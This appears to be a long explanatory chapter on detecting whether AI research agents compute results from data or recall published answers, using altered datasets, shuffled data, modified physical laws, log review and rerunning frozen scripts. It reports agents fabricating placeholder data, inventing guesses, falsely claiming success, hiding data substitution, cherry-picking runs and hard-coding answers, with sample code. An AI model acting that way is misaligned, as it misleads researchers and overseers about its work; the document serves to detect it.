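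Keeping a result secret also makes the experiment harder for others to check. Because the second paper in the shadow evaluations was still unpublished, Kirgis and colleagues withheld the agent's version of it and the detailed logs.

The method also takes a lot of expert time. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, write that their team spent over a hundred hours analysing the logs, and the reviewers had to assess each paper in depth. They plan to run shadow evaluations regularly, which would require a steady supply of researchers willing to share unpublished work. A numerical check would need less expert time because software can do the grading, but someone would still have to provide unpublished data and an answer.

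The hospital could keep a test usable for longer by using a result it never intends to publish, such as an internal audit of its pain clinic. Unless the hospital ran the model on its own computers, each run would still send the data to the company that operates the model, so the hospital would need permission to share the patients' records and an agreement that the company won't train on them.

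## Using data on which the remembered answer is wrong

An unpublished result stops being a useful test once it becomes public, but a tester can make an old study usable again by changing its data so that the remembered answer is wrong. Suppose the hospital edits the pain trial's file so that a sound analysis gives 0.45 instead of the published 0.18. An agent that analyses the file properly should report something close to 0.45. If it reports 0.18, it has probably recalled the number, copied it, looked it up or adjusted its analysis to reach it.

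On the original file, an agent with a wrong analysis can match by recall, with probability r, or by luck. On the altered copy, the remembered answer is a miss, so such an agent matches only if it reports its own result and that result happens to be right, which has probability (1 − r)g. With s = 0.95 and g = 0.05, the likelihood ratio for a match is at least 19 for any r, compared with 1.8 on the original file at r = 0.5. If agents with correct analyses also report the remembered result instead of their own at the same rate r, the factor 1 − r cancels and the ratio is exactly 19.

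A wrong answer on the altered file is also more informative. An answer of 0.18 suggests that the model recalled the published figure, and another wrong answer, such as 0.30, suggests an ordinary mistake. The correct answers for the original and altered files must differ by more than twice the tolerance, or one number could match both. The tester should also try likely mistakes on the altered file, such as reading the blood pressure zeros as real measurements, to make sure none of them gives 0.18.

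### Kinds of altered copy

The most direct method is to keep the patients and their background measurements but generate new outcomes with a chosen effect. The tester then knows the true effect and doesn't have to trust the published analysis. Because of random noise, even a correct analysis won't give exactly the chosen effect, so the tester should score the agent against the estimate that a correct analysis of the new file produces.

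New outcomes can also expose special-casing if applying the remembered rule changes the answer. The pain trial's published analysis left out eleven patients. The tester can give those eleven slightly better outcomes than the rest, so that leaving them out lowers the estimate by more than the tolerance. If nothing in the file justifies the exclusion and the agent makes it anyway, its answer will be too low.

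Shuffling the columns breaks the link between treatment and outcome, so the correct answer is close to zero. An agent that still reports a benefit is either relying on something other than the data or misreading noise. If the estimate has a standard error of 0.10, a shuffled file will give a value between 0.16 and 0.20 about 3% of the time, so the tester should compute the estimate instead of assuming that it is zero. Shuffled data can't confirm that an analysis is correct, because most wrong analyses also give roughly zero, including one that treats the blood pressure zeros as real readings.

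Dropping rows keeps every remaining record genuine. If the estimate has a standard error of 0.10, removing a random half of the patients typically moves it by about 0.10, enough to distinguish it from the published one at a tolerance of ±0.02. The tester can draw several halves and choose one whose estimate is far enough from the published one. Dropping rows catches a remembered sample size as well as a remembered estimate. Resampling rows with replacement has a similar effect but creates duplicate patients, which a careful agent may rightly remove.

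Renaming variables removes a cue for recall but leaves the correct answer unchanged, so a model that remembers the answer can still get it right without analysing the data. Swapping names is different, because the column labelled "treatment" might now hold the patients' sex, and an agent that assumes it knows what each column contains will analyse the wrong one. The test is fair only if the documentation or the values let a careful analyst notice the swap.

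### Real and shuffled data from eleven studies

Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, compared an agent's answers on real and shuffled data. They used eleven datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, from BLADE, a benchmark that pairs tables from published research with questions about them. The agent was OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.2-Codex at high reasoning effort. It was told to answer on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes) and to take statistical significance into account.

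For each dataset, the team ran the agent 100 times on the real data and 100 times on data in which they had shuffled every column independently. They also made one small change in every run, which should not affect a competent analyst. There were five such changes, with 20 runs each on the real and on the shuffled data:

- adding irrelevant columns
- replacing the column names with generic ones such as "feature1"
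- swapping the column names among themselves
- opening the question with a strong belief that the answer is yes
- opening it with a strong belief that the answer is no

The Yes check tests whether the agent reliably leans towards yes on the real data. The team resampled the 100 scores 10,000 times, and a dataset passes if the average is 50 or lower in less than 5% of the resamples. The Overlap check compares the scores from real data with those from shuffled data. It draws a smooth curve through each set and measures the area the curves share, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical curves. A dataset passes if the overlap is below 0.2, a threshold the user can change.

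| Question | Average score, shuffled data | Average score, real data | Overlap | Checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do better-looking instructors get higher teaching ratings? | 7.2 | 69.9 | 0.000 | Both |
| Do humans lose more teeth than other primates? | 26.5 | 93.9 | 0.019 | Both |
| Do age, sex and help affect how well chimpanzees crack nuts? | 30.4 | 70.0 | 0.069 | Both |
| Do darker-skinned footballers get more red cards? | 23.2 | 64.3 | 0.052 | Both |
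| Does gender affect mortgage approval? | 29.8 | 53.5 | 0.102 | Both |
| Do schools with fewer students per teacher do better? | 17.3 | 55.8 | 0.280 | Yes check only |
| Do group size and location affect who wins fights between groups of capuchin monkeys? | 24.5 | 29.9 | 0.540 | Neither |
| Do feminine hurricane names lead to fewer precautions? | 21.1 | 27.6 | 0.549 | Neither |
| Does a simplified web page help people with dyslexia read faster? | 24.6 | 21.4 | 0.681 | Neither |
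| Do people with children have fewer affairs? | 30.5 | 20.5 | 0.746 | Neither |
| Does children's reliance on the majority vary with culture and age? | 31.9 | 34.5 | 0.842 | Neither |

Five datasets passed both checks and five failed both. The schools dataset passed only the Yes check. Its average score on real data was slightly higher than the mortgage dataset's, but its scores varied more and overlapped more with those from shuffled data.

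Single runs were unreliable, since any of the eleven datasets could produce a yes from one run, including the six that failed at least one check. Most classifications settled within about ten runs, but the mortgage result needed about 100. Rewolinski and colleagues also had a second agent read each analysis and predict how often a rerun would give a more positive answer. Its predictions correlated only weakly with what happened (0.34 on real data and 0.18 on shuffled data), so a tester can't replace the reruns by asking an agent to predict their results.

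Human analysts also disagreed on the football question. When three data scientists scored the reports of 29 human teams, 76% of the reports counted as a yes, compared with 86% of the agent's analyses.

On shuffled data, most of the agent's strong yes answers came from statistical mistakes. In one run on the affairs data, it obtained p-values of 0.78 and 0.87, which indicate no detectable relationship, and still reported a score of 80. In other runs, it tried several tests and based its conclusion on the lowest p-value.

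The team also ran simulations that varied how much signal the data contained. For each dataset, they fitted a regression, kept its predictions and added random noise until the predictions explained 0%, 1% or 10% of the variation in the outcome. With no signal, every dataset failed both checks. As the signal grew, the scores generally rose and overlapped less with those from shuffled data. Scores fell for the affairs and dyslexia datasets because the relationship in the data ran opposite to the one in the question.

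A very weak signal can lead the agent to answer yes if the dataset is large. When the team replaced the shuffled data with data containing a 1% signal, the football and mortgage datasets no longer passed both checks, because the agent tended to answer yes on the comparison data too.

### Noise and recall in the shuffled-data experiment

Shuffled data are a kind of altered copy, and the published answer to several of these questions is yes. The link between instructors' looks and their ratings, for example, appears in econometrics textbooks. An agent that repeated the textbook answer would have said yes whatever the file contained. The agent tested averaged 7 on the shuffled file, which is good evidence that it was not simply repeating a remembered answer.

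The monkey data support the same conclusion. The title of the original article by Crofoot and colleagues states that the location of a fight outweighs the advantage of numbers. Memory of this article would have pushed the agent towards yes, at least about location, but it averaged 30 on the real data. The hurricane result is harder to interpret because the agent leaned towards no, which could reflect either the data or its memory of the critics who disputed the original claim in the same journal.

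A high score on the real data can't show whether the agent used memory or computation, because both give the same answer there. An agent that applied remembered rules to a familiar table would pass both checks, since using the same rules on the shuffled version would turn up nothing. The simulations have a similar limitation, because their signal came from the original data and any effect ran in the original direction. Reversing the effect would have made the remembered answer wrong. Rewolinski and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have seen these datasets in training, which could have biased some of its answers.

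Generic column names are the change most relevant to recall, but the article gives no separate scores for each type of change. It reports only that the type of change explained less than 6% of the variation in scores for every dataset, and about 2.5% overall. With five types and 20 runs of each, chance would account for about 4%, so there is no sign that names mattered much, though a moderate effect is still possible. If only the runs with generic names differed from the others, they could differ by up to about 0.6 standard deviations without exceeding the 6% limit. That is 2 points for the teaching ratings and 10 for the mortgage data, where the average score was only 3.5 points above the midpoint. The agent also still had the research question as a cue.

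The team studied the effect of each change more closely on ten of the datasets, using a different agent, the one supplied with BLADE. A language model rated how similar the analyses were at each step. They varied least in their choice of main variables and most in their final conclusions, and swapping column names tended to change the conclusions most. Runs with the changes differed from one another about as much as they differed from runs without them, so the changes seem to have made the agent more erratic without pushing it towards any particular answer.

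### Altered laws of physics

Remembered answers are also a problem for researchers who test whether AI can discover scientific laws. A standard set of test problems uses 100 equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, and a language model can write many of them down without looking at the data.

In *LLM-SRBench*, Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tried two ways to keep a model from answering from memory. For 111 problems, they rearranged a Feynman equation to solve for a different variable. For example, a problem might ask for the distance between two masses instead of the force between them. For another 128, they combined familiar terms with invented ones. For example, the rate of a chemical reaction might include the usual term −kA, where A is the concentration, and an unfamiliar term such as kA²/(1 + βA⁴). A language model proposed the invented terms and checked that they were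 novel, and two experts checked that the resulting equations were plausible.

The best system recovered 31.5% of the rearranged equations. For the equations with invented terms, the best combination of model and method solved about 14% on average across chemistry, biology, physics and materials science. The best score that Shojaee and colleagues give for these equations, 28.1%, is for materials science alone. All the language models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may do much better.

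The team also included a baseline without access to the data, which tests recall. It recovered between 2% and 7% of the rearranged equations and almost none of those with invented terms. These rates are low partly because the team had already removed any rearranged problem that a model could solve without data. The systems did better on the original Feynman equations, even at the same length. Shojaee and colleagues interpret this as a sign of memorization, but part of the gap may exist because they filtered only the rearranged set.

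A model that remembers the law of gravitation can still use it when a test rearranges the equation, because solving for distance takes one line of algebra. Zheng, Tam and colleagues (2025) raise this objection in *NewtonBench*, and *A-SR* (2026) similarly warns that transformed equations can keep recognizable patterns. Adding invented terms is a stronger defence because the remembered formula no longer fits the data.

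In NewtonBench, Zheng and colleagues altered the operators or exponents of 12 real laws, so that a force might depend on the cube of a quantity instead of its square. They then adjusted the units of the physical constant to keep each new law dimensionally consistent. This gave 108 laws, each altered slightly, moderately or heavily. The agent runs its own experiments, for example by choosing two masses and a distance and measuring the force. In some tasks it observes the law's output directly, and in others it has to work backwards from the output of a larger system that includes the law.

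The table shows how often models without a code tool found the right form of the law, whether or not they got its constants right. The GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scores come from Zheng and colleagues. The others come from *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026), in which Yu, Feng and colleagues tested newer but smaller models.

| Model | Slightly altered law, alone | Heavily altered law, alone | Heavily altered law, complex system | All tasks |
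|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.3% | 87.5% | 40.3% | 75.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.5% | 69.4% | 16.7% | 65.4% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 94.4% | 56.9% | 12.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 86.1% | 44.4% | 3.7% | 46.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 78.7% | 25.0% | 7.4% | 37.7% |

GPT-5's score barely fell as the laws moved further from the familiar ones, so it must have worked them out from its experiments. The larger drops for other models are harder to interpret, because a heavily altered law is usually also more complicated. GPT-5 probably did worse in complex systems because the law was harder to isolate. All wrong answers are scored the same, so a more direct measure of recall would be how many of them were the original textbook law.

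Yu and colleagues come closer to this by sorting failures into types. In about a quarter of the failures they classified for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the agent had recognised evidence against its hypothesis but kept the hypothesis. An agent attached to the textbook law would do this, but so would one attached to a poor first guess. The team then gave the agent software that records each hypothesis with the evidence for and against it, and makes the agent review this record before answering. This type of failure fell from 15.7% to 9.5% of all runs, and overall accuracy rose from 46.6% to 60.9%. Accuracy also rose by 15 points for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 6 for Muse-Glimmer-30B. None of the three models is a flagship, so the scores are a poor guide to the strongest current systems.

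Altering a law's exponents may still leave the agent with a large hint, because it can start from the textbook version and look for the change. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) uses simulated worlds with more unusual forces. The agent places particles in these worlds and watches them move. Yu and colleagues found that an ordinary agent passed between 0% and 6% of these problems on a single attempt, although the pass criteria differ from NewtonBench's.

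*Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) has 15 basic scenes, of which 14 each change one physical law and one is a control with ordinary physics. An agent that has learned to expect a changed law may wrongly report one in the control. A tester who uses altered copies of a dataset should likewise include some unaltered ones, so that an agent can't do well by always rejecting the familiar answer.

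A test can also make memory insufficient by requiring an answer better than the published one. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) has 118 problems from current research, in which the goal is to find a formula that predicts held-out measurements better than the published formulas. A model that only recalls a published formula can only match it. The models beat the published formulas in some cases, but not reliably.

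### Published errors and failed replications

Sometimes the remembered answer is wrong even on unedited data. In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that countries with public debt above 90% of GDP had average growth of −0.1%. Three years later, Thomas Herndon, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin re-examined the data and found a spreadsheet error, along with questionable choices about which years to include and how to weight them. Their corrected figure was 2.2%. An agent that analyses the data and reports −0.1% has either repeated the original mistakes or taken the number from memory.

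Getting 2.2% no longer shows that a model analyzed the data, because the correction is so famous that the model has probably read it many times, along with an explanation of what went wrong. The same will be true of most errors that are well known enough for a tester to think of them. A better candidate is a little-known article whose correction appeared after the model's training cutoff. The model can then remember only the wrong number, while a sound analysis gives the right one. As with any date check, the tester has to look for earlier versions of the correction.

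Data from failed replications can also contradict the remembered answer. The model may have learned that an effect exists, while the new study's data show little or none. ReplicatorBench includes both studies that replicated and studies that did not, according to the Center for Open Science's *Benchmarking LLM Agents on Scientific Tasks* (2026). The agent has to preregister an analysis plan, carry it out and compare the result with the original claim. Graders assess its reasoning and how closely it followed its plan, as well as its final answer.

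Because the set includes both studies that replicated and studies that did not, an agent cannot get them all right by always agreeing with the original article or by distrusting psychology in general. Recall is still possible, because some failed replications are as famous as the original studies and the model may remember their results too.

### Implausible data and lost knowledge

An agent may be right to question altered data. If the tester shuffles every column of the pain trial independently, some patients will end up with more years of chronic pain than years of life. A good analyst would stop and report the problem, so scoring this as a failure would penalise the behaviour the hospital wants.

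The tester can avoid most of this by making smaller changes. Shuffling only the treatment labels leaves the rest of each patient's record intact. An effect of 0.45 is large for a painkiller but not absurd, whereas an effect of 3 would make an expert suspect a mistake. The instructions can also ask for both the estimate from this file and any concerns about the data, so the agent doesn't have to choose between them. An agent that answers "the file gives 0.45, but the published trial reported 0.18" has done the analysis and should pass.

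This kind of answer also shows that the agent can tell the file has changed, so it might analyse the altered copy more carefully than it would the original. This is not a serious problem for the hospital, because next year's trial will have no remembered answer either. The altered copy is a less realistic test for a journal that wants to know whether the agent would copy a published number during an audit.

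Generic column names such as "X3" remove a cue for recall, but they also keep the agent from applying knowledge that a good analyst would use. With new outcomes, the column names can stay as they are, so the agent can still use its medical knowledge and only its memory of the result is wrong.

### Separating memory from sensitivity to edits

A language model's answers can change after almost any edit. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Compared to What?* with 919 medical exam questions. DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time when they switched the patient's gender and 14.1% of the time when they only reworded one sentence, so the first figure alone is weak evidence of a gender effect. They then re-examined an earlier study that had found language models sensitive to patients' gender and style of writing. With rewording as the baseline, only 5 of 120 tests were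 statistically significant, about as many as chance alone would produce at the usual 5% level. The method can still detect real effects, since it found a clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from their biographies.

In *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models*, Bordt and colleagues found that accuracy fell by 6 percentage points when they changed well-known tables enough to break the cues for memory. Without a comparable edit that leaves those cues in place, it is hard to tell how much of the drop came from breaking them.

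Yang and colleagues recommend a baseline edit of about the same size as the edit under test, since larger edits are likely to change more answers. Reordering the rows of the pain trial would therefore be too small an edit to serve as the baseline for a file with an entirely new outcome column. A better baseline is a second file whose outcomes the tester also generated, but with the published effect of 0.18. The two files then differ only in whether the remembered answer is right.

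Suppose the agent gets the right answer in 90% of runs on the original file, 85% on the generated file with an effect of 0.18 and 60% on the generated file with an effect of 0.45. The 5-point drop is roughly how much using artificial data lowers accuracy. Memory could explain the further 25-point drop. The tester needs many runs on each file to estimate these differences.

The wrong answers are even more useful than the difference in accuracy. If the edit merely confused the agent, its wrong answers will vary, and few will match the published 0.18. If most of the wrong answers on the altered copy are 0.18, the agent is almost certainly getting that number from somewhere, though we can't tell from the answers alone whether it came from memory, a file or the web.

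## Reading the agent's logs and rerunning its code

When an agent reports 0.18, a tester can often find out where the number came from by reading the record of the agent's work. Agent software can log the agent's written reasoning, the commands it ran and their output, and the agent also leaves behind scripts and result files. This evidence is useful even for the original data, where recalling the published result and analyzing the data correctly give the same answer.

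### Tracing a number to the code that printed it

The tester works backwards from the reported figure. In the pain trial, they would first search the log for the output that contains it, perhaps a line reading "drug effect: 0.1804". They would then find the command that produced this output, the script it ran, and the line that printed the value. From there they would trace the calculation back to the line that reads the trial's data file. If they can trace every step, the number came from the data. If the steps lead back only to a number typed into the script, or to another file that no script created, the tester can't credit the agent with computing the figure.

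Searching the agent's files for a reported number isn't enough, because the number may be there but measure something else. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) checked 211 results in agent-written papers against the agents' own files. The papers came from a benchmark in which nine agents, including recent ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote follow-ups to published research. The team traced 158 results to the right source. Another 47 appeared in the files only as something else, such as a standard deviation that the agent's paper reported as an average, or one run's result that it reported as the average of several. The other 6 appeared nowhere in the files.

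A plain search accepted between 87% and 95% of the numbers that had no proper source. In one case, the value 0.1000 matched 24 entries in an agent's files, but none was the result the paper described. A figure with two decimal places, like 0.18, would match by accident even more easily.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore wrote a program that also compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels around it in the result files. It then tries nearby wrong values to see whether they match equally well. Of the 85 numbers that the program certified, 78 were traceable. But it certified only about a third of all traceable numbers, so its failure to certify a number is only weak evidence that the number is unsupported. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence as the human checkers, accepted 95% of the traceable numbers but also 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the program accepted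 7.

The program looks for numbers in result files but does not examine the code that wrote them, so it may not catch a number that the model recalled instead of computing. If a script contained the line "effect = 0.18" and saved that value under the label "drug effect", the program could certify it. The tester has to read the code to see where the number came from.

An untraceable number doesn't prove that the model recalled it. Of the six numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues couldn't trace, some came from earlier literature, and the agents had apparently worked out others while writing and never saved them. The team didn't classify any as fabricated. In a reproduction check, the tester can avoid this ambiguity by telling the agent in advance that its script must print every number it submits. Any number the script doesn't print then fails the check, whatever the reason.

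The order of events in the log can also help show where a number came from. If 0.18 appears in the agent's reasoning before any output has contained it, the agent must have remembered it, read it somewhere or guessed it. If the last regression in the log gives 0.12 and the agent then submits 0.18 without running anything else, the submitted number didn't come from that regression.

### What log reviews have found

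The astrophysicists who read logs for ReplicationBench found other problems besides the invented "best-guess" answers. Some agents gave up early, wrongly claiming that a task was impossible or needed too much computing power. Others said they got results by a procedure, such as visual inspection, that they had not carried out. Ye and colleagues write that a language model with suitable instructions can easily catch most cheating, especially guessing, though their main text gives no detection rate. The claim is plausible for guesses, because the log shows a submitted number but no calculation that could have produced it. After improving the instructions and the masking, Ye and colleagues saw no evidence of guessing in their final runs.

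Other reviews describe similar behaviour. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026) cites log analyses in which agents made up placeholder data after their experiments crashed, then reported the results as if the experiments had worked. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, mentions an agent that claimed success on all eight of its tasks when none had passed verification.

Some faults leave a record that looks more ordinary. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist v2, two systems that carry out machine-learning projects from idea to finished paper. They invented a task, classifying sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that the systems could not have seen it in training. They then flipped 20% or 30% of the labels in the test data, so a perfect method could score only about 80% or 70%, and a much higher score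 would mean that something was wrong.

Four of AI Scientist v2's twenty runs reported accuracies between 97% and 100%. The system had used only part of the data the researchers supplied or generated its own. It had not trained on the test data, which was the problem the researchers were looking for. Agent Laboratory also substituted data in two runs, and neither resulting paper disclosed it. One of those runs reported 66%, below the 70% ceiling, so the problem was not apparent from its score. The researchers found the substitute dataset by inspecting the run, and the reason recorded in the log was faster training or prototyping.

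Luo and colleagues also tested how the systems choose which experiment to report. They gave each system's scoring component five candidate experiments, ranked from best to worst on the training and validation data, which are used to develop a method. When the results on the test data followed the same ranking, AI Scientist v2 picked the top candidate 82% of the time and never picked the bottom one. When they reversed the test results and changed nothing else, it picked the top candidate 31.5% of the time and the bottom one 49% of the time. Agent Laboratory shifted in the same direction, but less. A system that selects experiments by their test results will report inflated accuracy, even if its code is correct.

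Press coverage made these findings sound worse. According to NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers*, which relays a report in *Science*, Shah told a research-integrity conference that the agents fabricated results when experiments went badly. Shah also said they ran experiments several times but reported only the best outcome. The preprint supports a narrower claim. It documents undisclosed substitute data, and a scoring component that favours good test results when researchers edit the numbers. Both systems ran on models that are now out of date.

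### How reliable the reviewers are

Luo and colleagues then measured how much the logs and code help a reviewer. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 200 projects for each of four kinds of fault, half of them faulty. It classified 51% correctly when it saw only the finished paper, which is about chance, and 74% when it also saw the logs and code. With the logs and code, it caught 78% of the faulty projects but also flagged 30% of the sound ones. If 10 projects in 100 were faulty, it would catch about 8 and raise 27 false alarms. The researchers inserted some of the faults by hand and edited the logs to match, so the results may not carry over to faults that arise naturally. Newer models may be better reviewers.

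The choice of reviewer also matters. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the benchmark's submissions for integrity using the official instructions. It passed 12, while the official grader, GPT-6 Astra, had passed 6. The quality of the record matters too. In *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), AI auditors checked 50 claims from each of three research agents, after the team had inflated half of the claims. The auditors were more accurate on the records of DiscoveryAgent, which saves a detailed history of its work, than on those of the other two agents. This evidence comes from the system's own developers, but the result is unsurprising because reviewers can't trace unrecorded steps.

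The safest way to use a model reviewer in a reproduction check is to have it point to lines in the log that a person can look up. If it claims that the agent typed in 0.18, for example, a person can easily check by opening the script.

### Scoring how agents use evidence

Most log reviews look for faults, but *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents reason. The study, led by N. M. Anoop Krishnan and Kevin Jablonka, covers more than 25,000 runs on tasks from eight scientific domains. In one task, the agent has to identify the metal ions in a simulated solution by adding reagents and watching for colours and solids. If it suspects silver, adds chloride and sees no white solid, it should abandon that hypothesis.

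The team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label each step in a sample of logs as, for example, a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence or a change of belief. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* gives the sample size as 619. The model also marked which steps depended on which others, and had to support each label with a quotation from the log. On 25 logs that people also labelled, its labels matched theirs 95.7% of the time.

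| Pattern | Share of logs |
|---|---|
| Agent gathers evidence and proceeds without using it | 68% |
| Agent makes a claim without testing it | 53% |
| Agent never changes a belief | 71% |
| Agent revises a belief after contrary evidence | 26% |
| Agent tests one hypothesis in several independent ways | 7% |

A log counts in the first row if the agent ignored even one result, so these figures are not error rates. The pattern was most common, at 82%, in tasks that follow a well-defined procedure, such as molecular simulation, where the best agents came close to a perfect score. Many outputs in such a procedure probably need no response. In tasks that depend on testing hypotheses, the rate was 60%, and the agents did much worse.

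Still, the agents often reached correct answers without using all their evidence, which a score based on answers alone can't detect. Suppose the agent in the pain trial prints a table in which some patients have a blood pressure of 0, then fits its model without mentioning them. Even if its estimate is within the tolerance, the tester has learned that the agent may not report such errors in next year's data.

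The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, so current agents may use evidence better. Ríos-García and colleagues go further than their experiment allows when they conclude that improving the software around a model can't fix the problem. The two kinds of agent software they tried made little difference, but neither made the agent keep a record of its hypotheses and the evidence for them. Software that Yu and colleagues built to do this raised accuracy on the altered laws of physics.

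### Rerunning the script without the model

A tester can check the agent's code more directly by rerunning it without the language model. A script run this way can't use anything the model remembers unless it is written in the script. This is a strong argument, though it rests on logic rather than experiment.

1. Before the agent starts, the tester tells it to submit one script that goes from the raw data file to the final number.
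2. When the agent submits, the tester freezes the script by saving a copy that the agent can't change.
3. The tester runs this copy on a clean machine that has only the necessary software and the original data file. The machine has no internet connection, so the script can't look up the answer or call a language model. It also has none of the agent's other files, because one of them might contain 0.18.
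4. The tester runs the same script on an altered copy of the data, in which a sound analysis gives 0.45.

| Result on the original file | Result on the altered copy | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 0.45 | The script computes the effect from the data |
| 0.18 | 0.18 | The script contains the number |
| 0.18 | Something else | The analysis suits only the original file, perhaps because of a remembered exclusion or two mistakes that happened to cancel out |
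| Not 0.18 | Anything | The script didn't produce the reported figure |

Rerunning the agent's script on an altered copy of the data tests the analysis the agent wrote for the original file. If the tester gave the altered copy to the agent instead, the agent might notice the change and work more carefully. Rerunning the script also takes little compute, so the tester can make a hundred altered copies with effects ranging from −0.5 to 0.5 and check that the script's results follow those of a reference analysis.

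With the model gone, a memorized result can survive only as something written in the code. The simplest form is a constant:

```python
fit = ols("pain_change ~ drug + bp", data=df).fit()
effect = 0.18
print("Drug effect:", effect)
```

The script fits a real regression and then ignores it. A reader who skims the code, or a reviewer who only checks that a regression took place, could miss this. The other form is a branch, a piece of code that runs only if some condition is true:

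```python
if len(df) == 412 and "bp_enrol" in df.columns:
    effect = 0.18
else:
    effect = fit.params["drug"] / sd
```

This script identifies the pain trial by its 412 rows and the name of its blood pressure column. It analyses any other file properly, so the altered copy exposes the branch only if it keeps both features. If the tester had made the copy by dropping half of the patients, the script would have computed the right answer and passed. At least one altered copy should therefore keep the file name, columns, number of rows and patient identifiers, and change only the outcomes.

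A branch could also depend on something that any alteration changes, such as the exact average of the pain scores, so the tester should search the code as well as run it. Searching for "0.18" finds both examples above but would miss 18/100 or 0.1796, which rounds to 0.18. It is better to list every number in the script, along with every condition that refers to a file name, a row count, a column name or a particular patient. Python's standard tools can list the numbers in a few lines. Most will be harmless, such as the 0 that marks a missing blood pressure or the 1.96 in a confidence interval, so the tester looks for numbers that would make no sense in an analysis of another trial. A list of eleven patient identifiers is suspicious even if the published effect appears nowhere in the code, and so is a line that multiplies the estimate by 1.5, which would turn the mistaken 0.12 into 0.18.

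An agent may write code with a fallback answer, such as setting the effect to 0.18 if the regression fails. If a missing software package makes the regression fail on the clean machine, the script will print 0.18 and appear to have reproduced the study. Running the script on the altered copy reveals the fallback, because it prints 0.18 again.

It is unclear how often agents write such code. In the benchmark that Alfaqeeh and colleagues studied, the official grader found hard-coded values in about 1% of the cases where it checked for them. But those agents were doing new research and had no published answer to type in, so the rate could be higher in reproduction checks.

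### What the rerun can't detect

If an agent tries twenty reasonable analyses and submits the one that gives the 0.18 it remembers, the script contains no remembered number and computes its result from the data. The script will often pass on the altered copy of the data too. The altered copy may expose a faulty analysis that matched by accident, but a defensible analysis will give a defensible answer on both files.

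In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) gave two agents the same US health survey and told one to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no link. Both had to make choices that an epidemiologist could defend. The first found that each extra 10 nanomoles of vitamin D per litre of blood went with a depression score 0.045 points lower (95% confidence interval 0.023 to 0.068 lower). The second agent's estimate, converted to the same units, was 0.005 points higher (0.050 lower to 0.060 higher). The first estimate lies inside the second interval, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. But one agent would report a significant link and the other none, and rerunning each agent's code could confirm its result.

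The tester therefore needs a record of every analysis the agent tried. The agent shouldn't keep this record, because it could leave things out. Software outside its control can save each command, each version of the script and each output. The tester can then count how many estimates the agent produced before submitting one, and see whether it stopped as soon as 0.18 appeared.

Logs have revealed that agents selected their best results without clearly disclosing it in their final reports. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe a 2026 case study called InnovationEval, in which agents ran many nearly identical experiments and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents' reports mentioned this only in passing or not at all, although the logs showed that they knew what they were doing. Little of the claimed improvement remained after the researcher removed the selection that broke the rules.

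A log of commands doesn't show why the agent moved from one analysis to the next. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) proposes that agents also record each hypothesis, its test, the resulting evidence and any change in belief. In the paper's experiments, an ordinary planning agent spent 83% of its steps on tests and none on updating its beliefs, so a reader would struggle to tell which result led to which conclusion.

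A complete log contains only what the agent wrote and ran. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite earlier research showing that a model's stated reasoning need not reflect the process that produced its answer, and the agent that Haklay and colleagues tested never said that it recognised its task. Searching the log for the study's title, its authors or a phrase such as "the published effect" is still worthwhile, because an agent that names the trial has recognised the data. Finding no such mention doesn't rule out recognition.

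An agent that remembers a paper's method but not its numerical result may write the right script on its first attempt. The log will then contain one analysis, the code will contain no suspicious constants, and the script will pass on every altered copy of the data. The agent might still do worse on a trial it had never read about.

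## A complete check on one familiar dataset

A tester can combine the methods described so far into a single check. Edwin Hubble's 1929 table of galaxies is a good dataset to practise on because it has only 24 rows and a language model has probably seen both the table and Hubble's result. The design below is only an illustration. Its parts come from studies described earlier, but none of those studies tested them all together.

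### Hubble's table and its many answers

*A Relation Between Distance and Radial Velocity Among Extra-Galactic Nebulae* (Hubble, 1929) lists the distances and velocities of 24 galaxies, which astronomers then called nebulae. Distances are in megaparsecs (one megaparsec, or Mpc, is about 3.26 million light-years) and velocities are in kilometres per second, positive for galaxies moving away from us. Hubble put the nearest, the Small Magellanic Cloud, at 0.032 Mpc, with a velocity of 170 km/s. He put the four farthest, in the Virgo Cluster, at 2.0 Mpc, with velocities between 500 and 1,090 km/s. Astronomers now call the increase in velocity per megaparsec the Hubble constant.

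Hubble added the Sun's motion to his straight-line fit, because it raises or lowers a galaxy's measured velocity depending on where the galaxy lies in the sky. His equation therefore had four unknowns, the Hubble constant and three components of the Sun's motion. Solving it for the 24 galaxies individually gave 465 ± 50 km/s per Mpc, and solving it for nine groups of neighbouring galaxies gave 513 ± 60. He proposed 500 as a round number between the two. A rougher estimate, from 22 other galaxies whose individual distances he didn't know, gave 530.

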